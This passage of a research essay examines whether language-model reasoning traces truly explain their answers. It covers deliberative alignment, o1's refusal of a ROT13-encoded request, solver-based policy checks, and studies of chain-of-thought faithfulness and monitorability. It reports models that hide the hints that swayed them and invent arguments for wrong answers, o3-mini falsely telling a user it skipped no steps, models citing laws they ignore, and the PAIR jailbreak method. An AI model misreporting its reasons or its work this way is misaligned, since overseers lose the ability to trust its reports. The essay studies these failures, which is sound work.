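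Filtering selects traces that argue well from the policy, which matters to anyone who reads a trace as testimony, meaning the model's own report of its reasons. The judge cannot observe what drove the answer, so it could pass a trace that argues very well for an answer the model would have given anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this risk to a history teacher grading pupils' reflections on how they did their homework. The pupils all wrote about seeking out primary sources, but they had all used Wikipedia.

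Reinforcement learning that scores only the answer avoids most of that pressure, but it doesn't reward accurate traces either. When an answer scores well, training makes both the answer and the trace before it more likely, whether or not the citation in the trace changed the answer. The paper's introduction expresses the hope that such training will make models "right for the right reasons". The judge can check that an answer is right and, during filtering, that the reasons given are good, but it can't check that those reasons produced the answer.

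The final answer may be less trustworthy than the reasoning trace when it describes how the model worked. Halstead and Westover imagine a user who asks a model to use a particular method, but the model gets the answer another way. Admitting this would lower its reward, and a judge that can't see the trace can't catch a false claim to have followed instructions. In an example they chose because it was blatant, OpenAI's o3-mini was asked to run a short program by hand without skipping steps. According to a summary of its reasoning, it skipped some, but it told the user that it had not. Halstead and Westover acknowledge other explanations, including that the request was so absurd that the model took it as permission to pretend. Their argument about incentives still applies to reasons given in an answer, because the judge scores how the answer reads without seeing the trace that might contradict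 it.

### The encoded request

OpenAI published an abridged trace from o1, the first model in the series, to illustrate the method. A user had sent a message in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and told the model to respond to it without printing the decoded text. The message asked for the best way to take payments for the user's porn site that would be "untraceable so the cops can't find me".

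The model decodes the message letter by letter. It calls the request "disallowed or borderline disallowed", then writes "Let's check the policy." It reasons that running a porn site might be legal, but that wanting to hide from the police suggests something illegal. Citing the policy, it classifies the message as a request for help with wrongdoing. It also considers the odd instruction about not printing the text, infers that the user is trying to trick it, and concludes that it must refuse. The user receives only the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

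The argument is easy to follow, with a rule against facilitating wrongdoing, a fact about what the user wants, and a conclusion. Its weakest step is the one from hiding to lawbreaking, since the owner of a legal site could fear harassment by the police. Baum and colleagues would call that a disagreement of relation, because both sides accept what the message says and differ over what it supports. But the user cannot raise this objection, because the refusal mentions neither the rule nor the phrase that triggered it. OpenAI says that the answer follows its style guidelines for hard refusals, so the brevity also comes from policy. The published parts of the trace never discuss how much to tell the user.

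In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger Zvi found the reasoning "square" and a little slow, but thought it reached the right answer for the right reason. This is a fair assessment of the argument, but not of what caused the refusal.

### Recalled rules and rules looked up

When the model writes "Let's check the policy", it recalls the policy from training instead of reading a document. OpenAI removed the policy from the examples before fine-tuning so that the model would not need the document. The model produces the wording of a rule one token at a time, like everything else it writes, and no part of the process compares the result with the original. A citation might match the policy word for word, paraphrase it, or blend two rules. It can also be out of date. The full paper describes OpenAI's policies as likely to keep evolving, and a model that learned last year's version may keep citing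 it until somebody retrains it. GenEth, by contrast, stored its principle and printed the clause it had used.

A model can also look the rule up. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) trains models to call a tool that returns the policy when they need it. The call leaves a record, so an auditor can compare the rule the model received with the rule it cites. The training also penalizes models for falsely claiming to have consulted a policy or database. A separate model checks for such claims, and "Let me check the policy database" is among the phrases it looks for. o1's line about checking the policy might well count as a false claim under that test.

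In the same work, a model polishes the reasoning in the training examples, with instructions to insert at random a remark that the request seems normal but that "for maximum rigor" the policy deserves a check. A model trained on those examples may later write that it is checking the policy for the sake of rigour. The check would be real, but the stated motive would come from a remark inserted at random, so readers should be careful with traces of either kind.

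### Adding precedents to rules

A model that can recite its rules may still apply them too rigidly. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an instructor who sets up a simple website for students to attack. A rule against generating cyberattacks would lead a model to refuse to help, though the exercise is harmless if the attack code would be hard to use against real systems. Lawyers deal with this problem by reading statutes together with precedents, which show how courts have applied a general rule to particular facts. Jin and colleagues tried the same combination on language models.

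They first changed only the prompt, without training the models. In one version, they told the model to reason from a long list of safety rules and cite the relevant ones. In another, they gave it illustrative cases and a very short rule, roughly to reflect on social norms and the law. They tested the models with harmful requests disguised by PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording a request until the target model complies. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

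| Model | No safety reasoning | Detailed rules | Short rule and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 44 | 78 | 72 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| Deepthought-8B | 84 | 56 | 48 |

Cases worked better than detailed rules for all three models. But for the two LLaMA models, either kind of safety reasoning was worse than none. Only Deepthought, a model built for reasoning, gained from it. The detailed rules also made every model less helpful with safe requests. Jin and colleagues suspect that long lists lead a model to match words to rules, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company, and to miss dangers that the list doesn't mention.

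Fine-tuning on 500 examples worked better than prompting. The success rate of the same attack on LLaMA-3-8B fell to 38 percent with rule-based reasoning and 30 percent with case-based reasoning. Some of the case-based examples still contained refusals with no reasoning, or faulty reasoning that ended in compliance. Jin and colleagues therefore developed case-augmented deliberative alignment, which uses reinforcement learning with a reward based on both the answer and the quality of the reasoning.

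In principle, precedents improve a justification because they show what a rule has meant in practice and let a person argue that her case is different. GenEth similarly linked each clause to the cases behind it. But a court's precedents are public decisions about actual disputes, whereas the model generates many of these scenarios itself, and no affected person had a chance to argue about them. The training requests are also mostly ones the model ought to refuse, sometimes with a hint about the reason, so the model is learning to write good reasons for a result that somebody has already decided.

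Rewarding the trace also brings back the danger that BlueDot described, but leaving traces unrewarded has drawbacks too. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that reasoning models separate safe from unsafe content better in their final answers than in their traces, and argues that rewarding only the answers may leave this mismatch in place. Its method therefore rewards both, to align the reasoning with the answer. Agreement makes the trace and answer easier to read together, but agreement that training has rewarded is poor evidence that one caused the other.

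### What the training leaves unchanged

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examines a common variant in which a strong reasoning model writes the traces and a weaker model learns from them. They combined seven teachers with six small students. The students picked up the style of reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour, and a larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

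When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had at first drawn an unsafe response drew a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe responses still tended to contain reasoning, and they resembled the original, untrained student model more closely than the safe ones did, both in token probabilities and in internal activity. The researchers used this resemblance to build a filter that samples eight responses and picks the one whose internal activity is least like the original model's. The filter cut successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on average across three tests, though it reduced general ability somewhat, and it still helped after reinforcement learning.

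The filter's success is good evidence that the old behaviour survives underneath the new reasoning. The size of the effect may not carry over to large commercial models, because the students had between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from other models' traces, whereas OpenAI's model learned from traces from its own kind of model. The study still shows that a model can acquire the manner of reasoning about safety from a policy without the policy determining what it does.

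### Principles supplied at the time of use

Another approach puts the rules back in the prompt. A children's tutor and a medical assistant need different rules, and the organisation deploying the model may want to change them, so *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason about whatever principles it receives. The model drafts a response, criticises the draft against the principles, decides whether to keep or revise it, and writes a final version. Anyone who has the prompt can compare the cited principle with the original wording, which removes the doubt about paraphrase.

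The model first imitates examples that a larger model helped to write, each with 8 to 15 principles. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model when a judge prefers its revision to its draft, with a safeguard against writing bad drafts on purpose. In 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons on principles absent from training, a judge preferred the trained models' results to those of the same models with the principles only placed in the prompt. Human raters also preferred the trained models' results overall, by a slightly smaller margin.

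Bell and colleagues also sorted the refusals into blunt ones, which offer no explanation or alternative, and principled ones, which offer at least some reason or an alternative. o1's reply to the encoded request was a blunt refusal. They compared the trained models with the same models given only the principles, and with the same models told step by step to criticise and revise.

| Version | Refusals | Blunt | Principled | Explains by principle | Offers an alternative |
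|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in the prompt | 3,224 | 18.1% | 81.9% | 80.6% | 66.4% |
| Told to criticise and revise | 3,175 | 14.3% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 72.5% |
| Reflect-Reasoning | 3,179 | 7.5% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 91.1% |

The models refused about as often in each version, but training cut the blunt refusals from about 580 to about 240. Most refusals cited a principle even without the training, so having the principles in the prompt explains a good part of the result. The larger change was in the alternatives offered, which matter to someone who needs another way to pursue a legitimate purpose. The reasons also appear in the answer itself, where the user can read them.

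The policies a model cites are not necessarily the reasons for its refusal. Two-thirds of the initial examples showed the model revising its draft, and the reward favoured successful revisions. The trained models then revised their drafts over 90 percent of the time. When such a model reports a fault in its draft, the fault may be real, or the model may be doing what training rewarded. Bell and colleagues warn that their results can't rule out final answers that are unfaithful to the reasoning. The method also has no explicit way to rank principles, so the prompt alone may not determine which one should take priority when they conflict.

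In another test, the prompt contained principles that encouraged harm. A theorem prover would have derived whatever those principles implied, but the language models complied with harmful requests only 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the time, with or without the special training. That is reassuring for safety, but it also means that earlier training, whose rules appear nowhere in the prompt, also shaped the answers.

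### What providers disclose

OpenAI has said that it used deliberative alignment on its o-series models, and it has described the order of the steps and the judge's access to the policy. That disclosure covers only those models as of 2024, so it does not establish how OpenAI or any other provider trained later models, or whether a judge rewarded their traces. Later research groups give more detail about prompts and rewards, but mostly for small open models that they trained themselves. Readers cannot know how much coaching contributed to a policy citation in a commercial model's trace unless the provider says which examples that model learned from and at which stages anyone scored its reasoning.

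Some researchers would prefer a model that writes no such reasoning. *More Thinking, Less Talking*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, argues that written safety reasoning can leak harmful information and show attackers how the model's defences work. The paper asks whether training can build the benefits of deliberation into the model's parameters instead. If it can, a provider could have a model that refuses the right requests without writing any reasoning that people could check.

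## What does a proof provide that a reasoning trace does not?

In OpenAI's example of the encoded request, o1 refused to help a user hide his porn site's payments from the police. The example is simple enough to rewrite as a proof.

### The encoded request as a derivation

Let *m* be the message and *h* the conduct it asks about, which is taking payments in a way that hides the site's owner from the police. One rule and two facts are enough:

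1. Rule: for any request *x* and conduct *y*, AsksHelp(*x*, *y*) ∧ Unlawful(*y*) → Refuse(*x*)
2. Fact: AsksHelp(*m*, *h*)
3. Fact: Unlawful(*h*)
4. From 1, putting *m* for *x* and *h* for *y*: AsksHelp(*m*, *h*) ∧ Unlawful(*h*) → Refuse(*m*)
5. From 2 and 3: AsksHelp(*m*, *h*) ∧ Unlawful(*h*)
6. From 4 and 5: Refuse(*m*)

Line 1 is a reconstruction from how o1 applied the policy, because OpenAI cut the text straight after "Let's check the policy." Line 2 is beyond dispute, since the user asked for exactly that, and so are lines 4 to 6. Line 3 is disputable because the step from hiding to lawbreaking is weak. In the trace, the wish to avoid the police at first only "suggests something shady or illegal", but two sentences later o1 describes the user as "requesting instructions on how to break the law". In between, o1 adds only that the user wants to avoid detection, which was already the reason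 for the suspicion.

Somebody has to decide whether line 3 is true before the prover starts. The prover can derive refusal if and only if line 3 is among the premises. The logic has no value between true and false for "suggests". A different rule could require refusal whenever a request gives good reason to suspect a crime, but people would disagree about what counts as good reason, and somebody would have to settle that before the proof began too.

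### Five differences

A proof has fixed premises, whereas a model writing a trace can add or change premises as it goes. For example, o1 first decodes the message as "so the cops can't find me" but later quotes it as "so the cops can't trace me". The slip is harmless here, but a prover would treat finding and tracing as unrelated unless a premise connected them. However, the trace does record doubts that the derivation leaves out, such as o1's first view that the request might be only borderline.

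A program can also check every step of a proof. Part of o1's trace is nearly as easy to check, because anyone can shift each letter of the cipher thirteen places and compare the result. For the rest, a reader has to judge whether each sentence supports the next.

In the derivation, the refusal depends only on lines 1 to 3. But the word "porn" alone might have made o1 refuse, whatever it wrote about the law. Experimenters can test the trace as a hypothesis about what caused the refusal.

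A prover gives the same result every time it runs on the same formulae, whereas a sampled reasoning trace can vary between runs. Sampling repeatedly can, however, indicate how close a case is, which a prover's single yes or no does not.

Finally, with a proof, we know in advance what changing a premise will do. Without line 3, the derivation stops at line 4. If somebody edits a sentence in a trace and lets the model continue, the result shows only what happened on that occasion. Asking a model to predict the effect of a change isn't a good substitute. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports that language models fluently explained the rules for who may use which files and services in a cloud system, but could not reason precisely about what those rules allowed. The paper's tool computes the set of allowed requests,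 has a language model put it into readable form, and discards the readable version if it differs too much from the computed one. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing rule changes from 39 to 93 percent.

### The case for interpretation

In classical logic, adding a premise never cancels a conclusion, which suits mathematics better than ethics. If the user adds that his site is lawful and that the local police extort money from people who run such sites, the derivation still ends in refusal unless somebody withdraws line 3 or writes an exception into the rule. A language model can take the new information into account even if nobody foresaw it. It can also apply open-ended terms such as "wrongdoing" without a definition, and it would at least produce an argument about the swerving car, a case that GenEth's principle could not settle.

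Even ordinary rules need this kind of reading. *PolicyGuard* (2026) deals with airline agents, language models that book and change flights for customers. A solver can easily check a rule about fares or dates, but a substantial share of the policy concerns the conversation itself, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the booking. PolicyGuard therefore has a second language model read the whole conversation before the agent changes anything.

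A model that can weigh context may not usually do so. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave everyday moral dilemmas to four models from three companies and told them to think step by step. In 50 to 72 percent of the outputs, the model expressed no uncertainty before choosing an action. In 15 to 31 percent, it named at most one person or group with a stake in the outcome. Cooper and Velásquez then told the models to go through the people affected, the consequences for each and the unknowns before deciding. The share of outputs naming at most one affected party fell to about 1 percent or less, and the share expressing no uncertainty fell to between 1 and 24 percent. Because the instructions asked for exactly what the researchers then counted, the result shows that models can list these things on request, but not that the lists changed their decisions.

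### Scoring the steps of moral reasoning

Most tests of moral reasoning score only the verdict. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) presents AMAeval, which scores two steps that lead to the verdict. The model first derives a precept, which states what an abstract value requires in a particular situation. In one example, a terminally ill patient asks a doctor for help to die, and the value of sanctity yields the precept that the doctor should uphold the sanctity of life. The model then judges whether a given action complies with the precept. Only this second step is deductive. Deriving the precept is closer to the work behind line 3, since no rule of inference leads from "sanctity" to what the doctor should do.

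When the models wrote the reasoning themselves, 17 of the 18 scored lower on deriving precepts than on applying them. The best model overall, Qwen 2.5-32B, scored 70 percent on deriving and 97 percent on applying. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scoring classifier matched human annotators only 75 percent of the time on each task. Galatolo and colleagues left out reasoning models because, they argue, the thinking of these models often "resembles a stream of consciousness rather than proper reasoning".

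*MOREBENCH* (2025) grades reasoning traces, or summaries of them where companies keep the originals private. Its 53 experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. For half of the dilemmas, a language model then judged which criteria each trace met. Fourteen models from 2025 met 81 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48 percent of those for "logical process", which means explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not account for the possibility that students who relied on an AI chess tutor might play worse in their next tournament. MOREBENCH scores had almost no correlation with scores in mathematics or programming.

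This may be too harsh on the models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that many of the criteria were too specific, although the benchmark's instructions asked for points that most good answers would include. They had a language model rewrite 44 percent of the criteria in more general terms. The average score of 13 models' written answers then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. More general criteria are easier to meet, so some increase was inevitable. But two small models also met most of the rewritten criteria, which suggests that the original wording had hidden a good deal of competence.

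Neither set of criteria tests whether the conclusion follows from the reasons. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that there is still no formal method for checking whether an answer is logically valid. A trace could mention every consideration the experts wanted and still reach a conclusion that those considerations don't support.

### Translating a trace into logic

Errors in interpretation can also make a decision wrong without anyone noticing. A reader who sees a rule, a fact and a conclusion that fits them may never ask where the fact came from. Several groups have tried to expose interpretive steps by having a language model translate its reasoning into formulae for a solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulae can all be true together and what follows from them.

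*Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) describes Logic-Explainer, an early attempt in ethics. GPT-3.5 names the moral norm that a statement such as "I crushed the frog" violates and explains why. It then translates the explanation into the logic programming language Prolog, and a solver tries to prove that some norm was violated. If the proof fails or shows that a different norm was violated, the system keeps only the facts the proof used and prompts GPT-3.5 for the missing ones. After three rounds, 65.1 percent of explanations were valid for easier statements and 55.2 percent for harder ones, compared with 22.9 and 10.3 percent for ordinary chain-of-thought explanations.

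An explanation counted as valid when the solver arrived at the same norm as the model, which tests agreement rather than truth. In the frog example, the rule is that physical harm to an animal violates the norm of care, but the explanation doesn't include the premise that crushing is physical harm. The solver supplies this morally important step by scoring how similar the words are in meaning, though the result looks like a proof. "Crush" scores 0.672 for similarity to "physical harm", while "pushing force" scores 0.823, so the proof goes from crushing to compression to pushing force to harm. A gentle nudge that the model described as a pushing force would match equally well.

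*VeriCoT* (2025) checks a trace one step at a time. A language model turns each step into a formula, and a solver tests whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the system searches the surrounding text for premises that would support it and marks the step as ungrounded if it finds none. Applied to o1's trace, this check should flag the claim that the user wants to break the law. But the system might generate the premise "people who hide from the police are breaking the law", and the step would then pass. A reader could still see that premise and object to it.

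### A solver that checks answers

Amazon Web Services sells a service of this kind to companies that want to check what their chatbots tell people about company policy. An, Bayless and colleagues explain it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* using a park's admission fees. Admission costs $37.50 in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40 percent off, or 25 percent if they pay partly with credits, and pay a $10 processing fee. Credits cost 60 cents each but are worth a dollar, come in fives and can cover up to half of the admission. A 10 percent tax applies to "the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior with $35.40 that she can't afford to visit.

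She can get in by using credits. The fee before tax is then 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = $38.125. She can cover $15 of that with credits that cost her $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash, so with tax she spends (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34. Without credits, she would pay (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, so the chatbot's answer seems right if credits are ignored. The solver found the solution with credits, while two Claude models accepted the chatbot's answer and gave plausible but faulty reasons.

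The solver's result depends on reading "the final expense" as the amount the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125 instead, the visit with credits would cost $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. Both readings are possible in ordinary English, so the arithmetic is certain only after somebody has chosen one.

The service has two safeguards against bad translations. Experts can inspect and test the translated policy before anyone uses it. Three language models also translate each answer separately, and by default the service approves the answer only if all three translations agree in meaning. The table compares this with a single translation and with a language model that judges answers directly after extended reasoning.

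| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4 percent for the version with three translations, which means that 0.6 percent of all its decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that approved nothing would score 100 percent on this measure. The service approved only 15 percent of the correct answers, and about one in eighteen of its approvals was wrong. That is somewhat better than the language model's one in fourteen, but far from the certainty of a proof. The errors seem more likely to come from translation than from the solver, and three models can agree on the same misreading.

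In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett propose another check, which they tried on Texas statutes. A model translates a statute into logic, translates the result back into English and then into logic again, and a program tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. A mismatch reveals a mistake and helps locate it, but a match is weaker evidence, because a model that misreads a phrase in the first translation may keep the misreading in the later ones.

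### A solver that blocks actions

The solver can also check what a model does instead of what it writes. *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) tested this on 50 simulated customer-service tasks under a 1,242-word airline policy. Before the agent changed a booking, a language model extracted the relevant facts from the conversation and a solver compared them with a formal version of the policy. If the change broke a rule, the system blocked it and sent the agent the conflicting rules and facts. The share of invalid changes fell from about half to 29 percent, though the agent also made fewer correct changes. The agent also became more consistent. As the number of attempts rose from one to four, the share of tasks it got right every time fell by 26 percent, compared with 40 percent without the solver.

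Translating the policy was the hard part. One automatic translation ran to about 600 lines, and a language model judged that it covered about 95 percent of the policy. It included a rule that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but nothing that forbade cancelling later. The solver blocked only actions that contradicted the rules, so it allowed later cancellations. Under the standard that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2006, the agent would have needed a proof that an action was permitted, so the same omission would have blocked those cancellations. That is safer for the airline, but it would also turn away customers with a good claim under any clause the translation had missed. Winston and colleagues eventually corrected the rules by hand.

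More recent systems prove more, but only about the formal version of the rules. *Tether* (2026) can prove that an agent following a formal policy will never reach a state that has been declared bad, however long it runs. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program checks the translated rules for contradictions and for rules that have no effect, while a language model judges whether they mean the same as the original instructions. *LEANGUARD* (2026) states that its guarantees are relative to the formal specification and to trusted inputs.

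These systems check the agent's action but not its reasons. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) treats verifying a decision and verifying its explanation as separate tasks. An agent could pass the first check and still explain its decision wrongly, as the lender did in its letter. But when the solver blocks an action, the rules and facts it returns are the actual reason for the block, so a customer who received them would have a sounder basis for objecting than a trace can give her.

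A Danish project gives the language model an even smaller part. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chatbot for Covid-19 guidance in which a rule engine chooses the questions and reaches the conclusion. The language model only turns people's replies into values the engine can use. When the chatbot asks whether someone lives with the infected person and she replies "No way, it is my neighbor", the model records "No". The engine can't skip a required step, but it also can't detect when the model records a valid answer that the person didn't give. The chatbot therefore shows each interpretation under the reply, with a button to change it. Users still can't correct how the guideline was interpreted when it was turned into rules.

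## Does the cited rule decide the answer?

A solver that blocks a booking returns the rule that caused the block, but a language model may cite a rule that had nothing to do with its refusal. To test for this, researchers change one thing in the input, then check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons change with it.

A trace can be unfaithful by omitting something that affected the answer or by citing something that did not. The lender's misleading letter did both, omitting the postcode and citing the debts. Omissions are easier to catch because an experimenter can plant something that the trace ought to mention.

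### Hints that go unmentioned

In April 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether reasoning traces mention hints that change a model's answer. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured option A, and another hid the answer in what looked like metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the trace mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1.

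The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do this in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they made up an argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's example, the question is what increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model argues at length that fish is correct and never mentions the hint. A reader who knew little medicine might find the argument convincing.

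Anthropic also tried to get Claude's reasoning traces to mention the hint more often by training it on harder mathematics and programming problems, which should have made it rely more on its reasoning. The share of traces that mentioned it rose at first but levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 later open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. The share of responses that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models mentioned hints far more often in their thinking text than in their answers. Such rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models still switch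 to hinted answers, though less often when the hint is wrong. Most of them show only summaries of their reasoning, so outsiders cannot compare their full traces with those of older models.

These results show that a model can give a plausible argument for an answer that had a different cause. They don't show how often this happens when nobody has planted a hint. Anthropic points out that its questions were easy enough for the models to answer without written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may have to write down what it relies on. A hint about a quiz answer is also quite unlike a rule that a model cites as its authority.

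### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

To test a cited rule, the experimenter must do the opposite and change what the trace does mention. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) did this with law in *Cited but Not Consulted*. They gave seven open-weight models (8 to 70 billion parameters) the facts of a case and told them to reason step by step, name the authority they relied on and give a verdict. For most of the tasks, they then gave the models the same facts but asked about an unrelated authority.

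Their example is a detained man whose private medical letters prison staff have read without his consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, while Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the article it cites should find a violation of Article 8 and, on these facts, no violation of Article 3. If it finds a violation of both, it is probably reacting to the facts and citing whichever article the question mentions.

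The models named the correct authority in 66.7 to 100 percent of their outputs, but the instructions required them to name one and the question usually supplied it. The table shows how often each model changed its verdict when the authority changed, ordered from least to most responsive.

| Task | What the researchers swapped | Verdict changed, main samples | Verdict changed, where the right answer differs |
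|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the Convention | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | Subject area | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| US precedents | Name of the cited case | 0.0–21.7% | Not tested |

An unchanged verdict can be correct. A civil court that takes too long over a claim violates neither Article 8 nor Article 3, so a model that answers "no violation" under each article is right both times. The main samples contain many such cases, so even a perfect model would have kept some of its verdicts. Sadhu and colleagues therefore also tested cases in which exactly one of the two authorities required a positive answer. A model that gives the same verdict twice in these cases must be wrong once. The last column of the table gives these results, which are the best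 evidence in the study.

The precedent task is the weakest evidence. The models read an excerpt from a judgment and chose which of five holdings fitted it. The researchers replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" and changed nothing else. The rest of the excerpt may well have been enough to identify the holding, in which case ignoring the name was reasonable. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this. The highest figure, 76.7 percent, also needs some care because it comes from asking whether a Supreme Court opinion was about criminal procedure or economic activity, which are topics rather than laws.

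Even in the last column, a model might keep its verdict because it is bad at law and not because it ignored the article. A rough calculation helps to separate these. Suppose a model considers each authority properly but gives the right verdict only with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent. Its two verdicts will differ when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

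Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right in 88.9 percent of the Article 8 cases that it answered in the main sample. At that accuracy it would be expected to change about 80 percent of its verdicts, but it changed only 48.1 percent. On the confidentiality agreements it was right 76.7 percent of the time, so it would be expected to change about 64 percent of its verdicts, and it changed 8 of 12 (66.7 percent). These estimates assume that the swapped questions were as easy as the originals, which may not be true. Still, they suggest that the model often disregarded the article in the human rights cases, while its contract results are consistent with reading the clause and sometimes misapplying it.

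Rewording the question about Article 8, which should not affect the answer, also changed between 13.8 and 23.3 percent of verdicts across five models. Swapping the article changed between 31.0 and 58.6 percent for the same five, so the law did make a difference beyond the wording. For two of the five, substituting a placeholder with no legal standing changed more of the human rights verdicts than substituting a real article. That comparison is hard to interpret, because nobody can violate a provision that has no legal force, so changing from "violation" to "no violation" may be the right response.

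Most of the differences between models could be due to chance, because each figure for a model comes from about 30 cases, and the restricted contract figures come from only 10 to 12. Qwen3-14B's rate of 31.0 percent on the human rights cases, for example, has a 95 percent confidence interval from 13.8 to 48.3 percent. Larger models didn't reliably do better. The 70-billion-parameter model produced the highest figure on the Supreme Court task, but its 40.0 percent on the human rights cases was ordinary.

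The researchers also tried to find out whether the models had decided before they named the article. They read the models' internal state at the end of each sentence to find the point at which the verdict stopped changing. The models almost always named the article in their opening sentence, as the instructions encouraged, so this method could not have detected an earlier decision. Although the timing remains unknown, the swaps show that the models name an authority almost automatically, without necessarily depending on it.

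### When the written steps change the answer

Written reasoning may still affect a model's answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Sometimes they changed a number in a calculation, and sometimes they inserted a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. If the model then gave a wrong answer, they counted the error as having spread. The table shows the percentage of continuations in which this happened.

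| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

Gemma could solve the school mathematics problems regardless of its written reasoning. The harder it found a task, the more its answer depended on the written steps. The type of error does not mainly explain this difference, because when Jia and Mu altered numbers in both settings, Gemma carried the error through in 3.9 percent of the school problems and 64.5 percent of harder, multistep arithmetic problems.

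The figure for the hard puzzles may be too high, because the scoring sometimes counted correct answers as wrong. When people checked a random sample, they found that the errors had spread in 24 percent of the hard puzzles, compared with 44 percent under the automatic labels. They found 15 percent for exam questions and none for school mathematics, so the order of the three stayed the same.

The DeepSeek model, which learned from a model trained to reason, followed far fewer of the corrupted steps. Its written reasoning may still affect its answers. A model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" and corrects itself has used its written reasoning, but it will still score low on this measure.

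Jia and Mu measure only whether the text affects the answer, and make no claim about whether it reports the computation that produced the answer. Suppose the word "porn" led o1 to write that a request was disallowed, and that sentence then led it to refuse. Changing the sentence would change the answer, so the trace would pass their test even though it never mentioned that the word had triggered the refusal. To justify the answer, a trace has to both affect it and give the considerations that mattered.

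OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests the more practical question of whether someone reading the reasoning can predict things about the model's behaviour. For example, a monitor, usually another model, tries to tell whether the model cheated on a programming task or relied on a hint. Across 13 evaluations, monitors that could read the reasoning almost always did much better than monitors that saw only the actions and answers. Longer reasoning also made a model easier to monitor. These results are good evidence that traces contain a lot of real information, and they cover far more kinds of behaviour than the hint tests do.

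One of the exceptions, Scruples, is close to ethics. It is a collection of stories about personal conflicts, with readers' judgments of who was in the wrong. OpenAI used it to test whether a monitor could tell when a model had changed its judgment to please the user, and reported very low monitorability. Hard sums force a model to write down intermediate results, but a moral verdict can be one word. A model can reach that verdict without writing anything down, or write a respectable argument for either side. Difficulty doesn't guarantee that a monitor will succeed either, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

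Prediction is also an easier standard to meet than justification. An auditor may learn to tell from a trace's style that the model will refuse a request. That would help the auditor, but the person who made the request needs to know which consideration counted against her.

### Steps that only look important

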